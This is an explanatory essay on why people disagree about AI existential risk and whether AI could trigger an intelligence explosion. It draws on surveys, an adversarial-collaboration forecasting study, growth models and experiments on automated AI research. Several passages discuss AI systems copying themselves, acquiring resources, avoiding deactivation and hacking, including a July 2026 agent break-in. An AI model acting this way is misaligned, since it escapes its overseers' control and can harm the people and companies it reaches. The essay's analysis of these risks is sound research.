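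Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people in industry play down the danger. Karanam reports that the 3% figure was much the same in universities and industry, but O'Donovan and colleagues found researchers in firms more likely to think that the public worries too much. We can learn little about frontier developers from either result, because "industry" covers companies of every kind. Employees of the leading laboratories sometimes publish their own estimates of extinction risk, but those who do may not be typical.

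The second explanation is familiarity with the arguments. In Field's survey, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think others overstated the risks. Among those with a good knowledge of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that people disagree partly because their exposure to the arguments differs.

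The survey doesn't show this. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim of overstatement was 0.23, which means that either one statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. A job in safety research would also both teach someone the vocabulary and put them among worried colleagues. O’Donovan and colleagues point out that scientists have often blamed public mistrust of technology on ignorance, an explanation that social research has found to be flawed. That explanation deserves the same suspicion when people mistrust warnings about AI. LeCun and Narayanan, for instance, have publicly argued against the case for alarm for years, so their scepticism can't be due to never having heard it.

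Field also tested whether reading warnings about advanced technology changes opinions. The survey software randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading is little exposure to any argument. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether real familiarity changes minds.

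A live event at Harvard University in March 2026 did change people's views. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

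Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as those who didn't. If familiarity reliably produced concern, their estimates should have started higher. This counts against the simple version of the second explanation, but only weakly, because everyone there had chosen to attend an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The study also had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. It shows that a talk can raise newcomers' estimates by the end of the evening, but it provides no evidence that the new estimates are more accurate or will last.

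Question wording, the third explanation, is the easiest to test, because a pollster can put different questions to the same people. Quinnipiac asked one sample about human survival and then whether autonomous agents or human misuse worried them more. Most were concerned about survival, but only a third chose autonomous agents, so each result alone would give a different picture of public opinion. Saeri and colleagues' two rankings are a weaker test of wording, because the whole panel chose the top concerns but only specialists in each area rated its severity.

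Wording cannot explain all the differences between polls, though. Kestin and Soares collected results from different pollsters who had used the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement word for word. About 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% of the audience in 2026 before the talk began. These differences must come from who answered, when they answered, and how the pollsters found them.

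Surveys often differ in several of these ways at once. The Harvard audience's starting median was about 50%, ten times that of the AI authors in 2023, on nearly the same question. But the audience had chosen to come, and more than two years of progress in AI separated the surveys. Kestin and Soares had also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out government intervention. A sceptic who expects regulation to work could consistently give a low answer without that assumption and a high one with it.

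## Attempts to find where the two sides part

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, paid 22 people to argue about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Researchers call this format an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

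### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

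The sceptics began by reading essays on the case for concern, and most of them later questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups' estimates hardly changed. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes owed little to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of news that spring that governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

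Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group described its opponents' best arguments much as the opponents had. This is a better test of familiarity than Field's survey, though the institute had picked sceptics who had already taken part in one tournament on the subject and kept their estimates below 1%.

Both groups used the same form of argument. Sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. If five steps were needed and each had a 50% chance, for example, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%. The concerned group replied that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, including a solution to alignment and cooperation between rivals. Either group can multiply probabilities this way, so the method can't show which outcome to expect by default.

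Rosenberg and colleagues traced the defaults to broader views of the world. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither comparison is very close, since the world sometimes changes fast and the mammals didn't design or train the humans. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in practice.

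The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That excludes a future in which billions of people lived permanently under AI systems they could not direct, though this would be a clear case of loss of control. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, called the focus on extinction possibly misleading for a similar reason. The two sides still disagreed under a wider definition. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, their medians were 32% and 1%.

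Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

The Harvard event of March 2026 changed people's estimates more in one evening than eight weeks of argument had changed those of the institute's participants, but its audience had chosen to come. Kestin and Soares could match answers from before and after the event for only half of the roughly 180 attendees. Of these, 61% kept the same estimate, and the average rose by six percentage points to 57%. People who had known little about the subject also became much surer of their answers. After the event, the people who knew most gave lower estimates than the newcomers. Some attendees may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted,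 even though the poll was anonymous. The two studies are consistent with the idea that arguments change people's minds mainly when the arguments are new to them, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

### What would change their minds

Participants and staff at the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, usually by 2030, and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it were. Rosenberg and colleagues could then calculate each person's estimate for a no, because the numbers have to fit together:

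estimate now = (chance of yes × estimate if yes) + (chance of no × estimate if no)

The question that seemed likely to bring the most pairs of opponents together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The study gives a worked example for two participants under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

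| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, estimated now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into about 22%. Weighting the gap after a yes by 22% and the gap after a no by 78% gives an expected gap about one percentage point smaller than the present one. Rosenberg and colleagues put this reduction at roughly 5% of the disagreement.

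A yes would move Blake and Yael further apart. They would converge only if the answer were no, because Yael would then worry less. The median sceptic would respond more strongly to a yes than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants thought a yes would show that danger was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the abilities in time.

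The 5% figure is small partly for mathematical reasons. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, so no single question can be expected to move a firm sceptic far. The institute also did not ask how people would respond to several surprising events together. The result therefore shows only that no single question on the list was likely to settle much, and it doesn't rule out evidence changing people's minds.

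For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while most sceptics would not change theirs. Sceptics would respond if superforecasters changed their minds. The concerned group would too, but less than they would to alignment researchers. This could be mere deference, but it is also reasonable to think that careful people you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds.

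### Which of the 2030 questions have been answered

One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving either the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The median forecast for this kind of success had been 20% among the sceptics and 10% among the concerned group. But neither group thought the answer would be strong evidence about the danger. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if the answer was yes and about 24% if it was no. The sceptics' was 0.12% if yes and about 0.10% if no.

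AI has also almost passed the forecasting test, which was to be more accurate than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 standard questions. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. In a summer contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the humans had led by about 20 points. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. The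 institute needed conditional forecasts from its participants, who had to say how likely a catastrophe would be if something else happened first.

A third question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it had sought power, which could include hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance, and it was among the most informative questions for them. It is harder to score because the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 could count as a yes, depending on whether stopping a group of agents amounts to disabling the AI system behind them. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen this kind of problem, warning that people who expect danger would picture an alarming yes, while sceptics would picture one that met the criteria only technically.

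The break-in alone does not answer the METR question, because an agent that can enter another company's computers may still be unable to acquire resources, copy itself and stay running while people try to shut it down.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics, 40% for the concerned), and mainly disagreed about when it would happen. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being, and it included harm from deliberate misuse of AI.

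| Median chance of severe harm from AI | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the whole period | 60% | 70% |

(The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said never. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that machines would be slow to gain physical abilities, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely.

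This agreement is easy to overstate. Most evidence that people can forecast world events covers forecasts of two years or less, and the groups agreed only on a broad set of harms, most of which fall short of extinction. But the agreement does show that these sceptics did not dismiss the danger. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A government that accepted this view could act without first deciding which group was right.

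### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used what people had already said in public, whereas the institute needed two months of its participants' time. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series with many guests from science and technology, and had language models break each guest's opinions about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed.

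Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types. For each type, the table gives its share of all premises in the debate on existential risk, its share of root disagreements, and an example adapted from their analysis of two guests. A root disagreement is one that would remain if the two people settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
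|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block manipulation by other AIs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will be true | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is desirable | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
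| Definitional: what a term means | Permanent control of a superintelligence amounts to a "perpetual safety machine" | about 5.5% | about 4% |

To get the last column, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. In 82% of them, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The researchers then used the models to look for the premises where each of these pairs clashed. The last two columns would match if people disagreed about everything equally. Guests talked about present facts a great deal but clashed over them half as often as that would suggest, and over forecasts more than twice as often.

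This finding is fairly hopeful because claims about causes and forecasts can be tested, at least in principle, while better evidence would do little to settle a dispute that was mainly about values. Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. But Rosenberg and colleagues thought that part of the dispute was about how far to trust a long theoretical argument, which doesn't clearly fit any of the five types. Two people could accept the same premises and still disagree about whether that kind of reasoning has ever led to a correct prediction.

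Guests on one podcast do not represent AI experts, let alone everyone with a stake in AI, and people who struggle to agree on facts may be less likely to be invited. The method also relies on language models at every stage. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude did each task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the final decision, so some of the models came from companies involved in the dispute. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196, which is good evidence that the models reported the arguments fairly. But the percentages also depend on how the models classified the clashes, and some of those classifications are debatable.

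### Is progress gradual, and can failures be repaired?

One pair is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled. LeCun argued on the podcast that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures. He said that if an AI tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will filter out the attempt, as a spam filter would, and that any breakthrough will spread too fast for one party to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, while the software rewrote itself and hostile people interfered with it.

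Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, and Koçak and colleagues found that the two agree about the current state of the technology. The researchers identified three root disagreements. The first, a forecast, is whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety work to keep pace. The second, a causal question, is whether many well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is whether the historical pattern of every new weapon or trick meeting a countermeasure applies to a failure that nobody survives. The models labelled the third question factual, though it is at least partly a prediction.

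Gradual progress helps only if early failures are small, visible and similar to the later ones. A spam filter is useful even though it misses some messages, because one unwanted email does little damage. LeCun's argument requires either a filter that never misses a catastrophic attack or a world that can recover from one. It also requires the assistants themselves to be trustworthy, which is one of the points Yampolskiy disputes.

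Yampolskiy's argument also has a gap. He concludes that nobody can guarantee AI will stay safe forever, but the same is true of aircraft and dams. To show that disaster is probable, he also needs to show that the risk will persist. A 0.1% chance of unrecoverable failure each year adds up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. But if better safeguards keep shrinking the yearly risk fast enough, the total can stay low indefinitely. So the two could agree that perfect control is impossible and still disagree about whether the yearly risk will rise or fall as AI improves.

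Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal arguments on each side and summarised the debate as design versus emergence. Among the optimists, ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it did not evolve. Among the pessimists, twelve speakers described a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that leave no place for humans. The researchers matched the two sides' arguments by hand, so the label is their interpretation, but it fits the older dispute well. Samuel thought a machine's intentions came from its programmer, and Wiener thought a learning machine could outrun its maker's understanding. Both sides can cite modern AI as evidence, since developers design the training but cannot fully predict its results.

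### Who has forecast AI well

If the dispute is largely about forecasts, the accuracy of each side's past forecasts is relevant. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated its speed, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025 he suggested that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

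Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right, at 40%, and that the worst miss was an underestimate of 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity test. Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

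Most of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters. Superforecasters' record of predicting AI scores on mathematics tests weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to threaten humanity. It has much less bearing on the others, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the likelihood that society would respond to early harm. The two groups gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its chance of powerful AI gives a rough risk of catastrophe once such AI exists, about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Nearly all the disagreement is about this risk, which scores on mathematics tests do not measure.

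Company leaders also have the advantage of seeing unreleased models and deciding what to build next. This helps them predict what AI will do in a year, but it may not help them judge whether people could stop a system far more capable than any they have built.

Forecasts of danger are also much harder to check than forecasts of benchmark results, which arrive every few months and let forecasters learn from their mistakes. If this century ends without a catastrophe, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.12% will have given that outcome a 99.88% chance, compared with 80% for someone who put the risk at 20%. After seventy years of waiting, the outcome would favour the sceptic's forecast by only about 1.25 to 1.

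*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die with a star on one face and three other faces that may or may not have one, so the probability of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. A good record with ordinary dice would not help narrow that range, because it doesn't reveal what is on those three faces.

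## AI that helps build AI: would progress run away?

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway progress in AI. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

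Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, an essay that popularized the idea, quotes Good's argument with a condition that people often leave out. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is slightly circular, because the machine must already be obedient before anyone can rely on its advice about keeping it obedient. Developers who hope AI will help them solve alignment face the same difficulty.

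The argument also doesn't show that improvements would come faster or stay as large, even if every machine can design a better one. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) therefore applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to explosions, but also to cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress or where the gains soon fade.

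### Why the loop might fizzle

François Chollet, then a Google engineer and the creator of Keras, a popular neural-network library, attacked Good's idea in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, so a better brain achieves little without better tools, data and institutions. He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist. Science, for example, produces knowledge and instruments that help scientists do more science, yet by his reckoning it has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

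If AI can do research, any improvement that makes it cheaper to run also gives the company more researchers. This is an important difference from sciences such as chemistry, where a discovery does not quickly produce thousands of new researchers. Whether the extra researchers make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the size of each effect, which Chollet did not estimate.

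Economists have measured that difficulty in other fields. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI research also needs experiments. Researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works, which takes chips and time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists several published critiques along these lines. Some of the critics also argue that the case for an explosion rests on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth.

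### The growth model

Economists use a simple equation to weigh these forces against each other. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI research and development (R&D) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Builders and outsiders co-wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Hinton and Bengio.

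Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort. The rate at which software improves is then:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this stepping on toes. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β = 0, constant research effort improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, it adds a fixed amount each year, so each doubling of *A* takes twice as long as the one before.

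Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = c′ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table shows the effect with β = 1 and a one-year first doubling.

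| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 115% | 42 months | 20 years |

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. A modest change in λ is enough to switch between the two, so people who agree about the mechanism can still expect opposite outcomes. Software keeps improving even when progress slows. Ten doublings make it about a thousand times better, and in the bottom row they still take only twenty years.

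In the top row, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The equation can help show whether progress would speed up at first, but not how far it would go.

### A fixed stock of computing power

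The model assumes that research effort can grow without more chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers, though they allow for anything from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) they estimate OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 that correspond to a researcher's working day. But these automated researchers would all have to share the company's chips for their experiments.

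Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how much this matters by looking at the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, more researchers, or cleverer ones, can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing their experiments better. If σ is close to zero, researchers and computing power only work in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. A company with more drivers than taxis gains nothing by hiring another driver.

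Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, computing power and research labour were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. The other version accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that version σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, was about zero, which means extra research labour could not make up for a shortage of chips. They had little data, particularly on wages and how much computing power companies devote to research, so neither result is secure.

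The difference is whether small experiments are informative. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and a useful test takes 100 of them for a week. It can run 100 tests a week, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. More efficient training may not allow more tests. Each test needs fewer chips, but the company can also build a stronger final model with the same chips, and a test that resembles that model still takes the same share of them. Once the number of useful tests is fixed, extra researchers no longer add to effective effort. With β = 1, every doubling would then take twice as long as the last, even at λ = 1.2.

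Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. But they concede that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, and they say the evidence on computing power is mixed. Companies know how often their small experiments have misled them, so they could do much to settle this question.

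### How good are the estimates?

Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of training efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. They start from the current doubling time of 4.5 months. Without shortages of chips or data, progress would be ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

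This forecast is much less certain than it looks. Progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β is above 1. The central estimates for the three areas are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. The average value of λ is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling research effort multiplies the pace by about 2.6, although duplicated work should keep the pace from even doubling.

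Computing power may explain part of this. It grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that more chips made possible. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the ratio too high. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, with the same starting pace, a tenfold acceleration would take about two and a half years instead of 17 months. Software would first have to become 100,000 times better, compared with about 370 times in their calculation, and nobody knows whether it can improve that much.

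In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) examines one form of this bias. Some techniques help more in larger training runs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it and four times as efficient once the company has scaled up its training. During an explosion driven by software alone, the company could not scale up much, so it would get only the smaller gain. Davidson, a co-author of the Chan paper, agrees that this makes an explosion less likely. But he thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, because their computing power grows little between measurements. He is guessing about how they measure it, and asks them to publish the data.

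Data may limit progress as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Automated researchers could select and generate data too, so this doesn't rule out runaway progress. But if the result holds for large models, new algorithms account for less of past progress than is usually assumed. Epoch AI also reports, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

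### Do AI tools speed up AI researchers?

Faster progress means that AI research moves more quickly with AI's help than without it. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as progress that would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power for training and other outside inputs stopped growing. Neither amounts to loss of control, because progress could accelerate under firm human direction. People could also lose control of a system that was improving slowly.

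Nearly all the measurements so far concern whether AI speeds up progress. The best-known experiment is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

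That result no longer describes current AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up materially. But the trial's design had stopped working well, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. If they hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial underestimates how much it helps. The 2025 trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

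Many of the larger figures rely on such impressions. METR (2026) cites self-reported estimates that AI makes people about four times as productive (from Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model) and about twice as productive (from METR's own research). Both reports urge caution. Anthropic also found that Mythos led its staff to merge eight times as many lines of code, but that does not mean they did eight times as much research.

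Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. It also reported that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The 26% figure doesn't necessarily mean that R&D has sped up dramatically. If it were a share of working time and AI did that part instantly, staff would get through about 35% more work, plus whatever they gained from AI's help with the rest. The trend matters more than the current figure, because the same calculation gives a tenfold gain once AI does 90% of the work.

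OpenAI describes similar progress. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), a Chinese explainer, reports that in September the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and now aims for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the company's self-improvement index, up from 41.7% for its predecessor. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of questions or how it weights them, so 57.9% does not mean that AI is more than halfway to improving itself.

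In July 2026 the start-up Weco reported that an agent had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that the result beat a version human engineers had worked on for two years. This is AI improving AI, but according to the same article, nobody has publicly shown that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement, which a runaway loop would depend on.

### Can AI do the research by itself?

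Two experiments in 2026 gave AI whole research problems instead of coding tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new method for improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and neither AI had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

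Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, apparently by reusing existing methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better, but still didn't match the human method's gain. The models evidently had trouble carrying out research ideas as well as coming up with them.

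The test covers only one invention, and it is demanding because the researchers picked a human method that had worked well enough to publish, while most ideas in AI research fail. A typical human researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have ended up with nothing. The result shows that these models could not reliably reproduce a good piece of human research, but it doesn't show how they compare with an average researcher.

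In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors, who graded the agents' papers, rejected both. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may grade other approaches harshly. Still, agents failed at the same kind of work in Epoch AI's test.

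METR studied a narrower problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, then let agents spend over $10,000 on the problem. Two older models only pursued apparent gains that were random variation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but they outperformed human labour only up to a budget of about $3,000 at most. METR considered these gains modest, though it did not test people and agents working together, which may be how AI helps most.

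Agents have done better elsewhere. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem, and an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. AI's successes in mathematics suggest that it can produce original ideas when it can check them cheaply. A proof checker quickly gives a result that doesn't depend on chance, while a training experiment may cost thousands of dollars and appear to succeed by luck.

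Chan and colleagues agree with the sceptics that AI has not yet automated AI research, and they say that productivity gains remain below the level needed for an explosion. Unlike the sceptics, they expect newer systems to be approaching that level, partly because of how quickly AI systems have learned to do longer tasks. According to METR figures cited by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455*, the length of task that leading models can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. Chan and colleagues note that, if the recent trend continues, AI will complete projects of several months by mid-2028.

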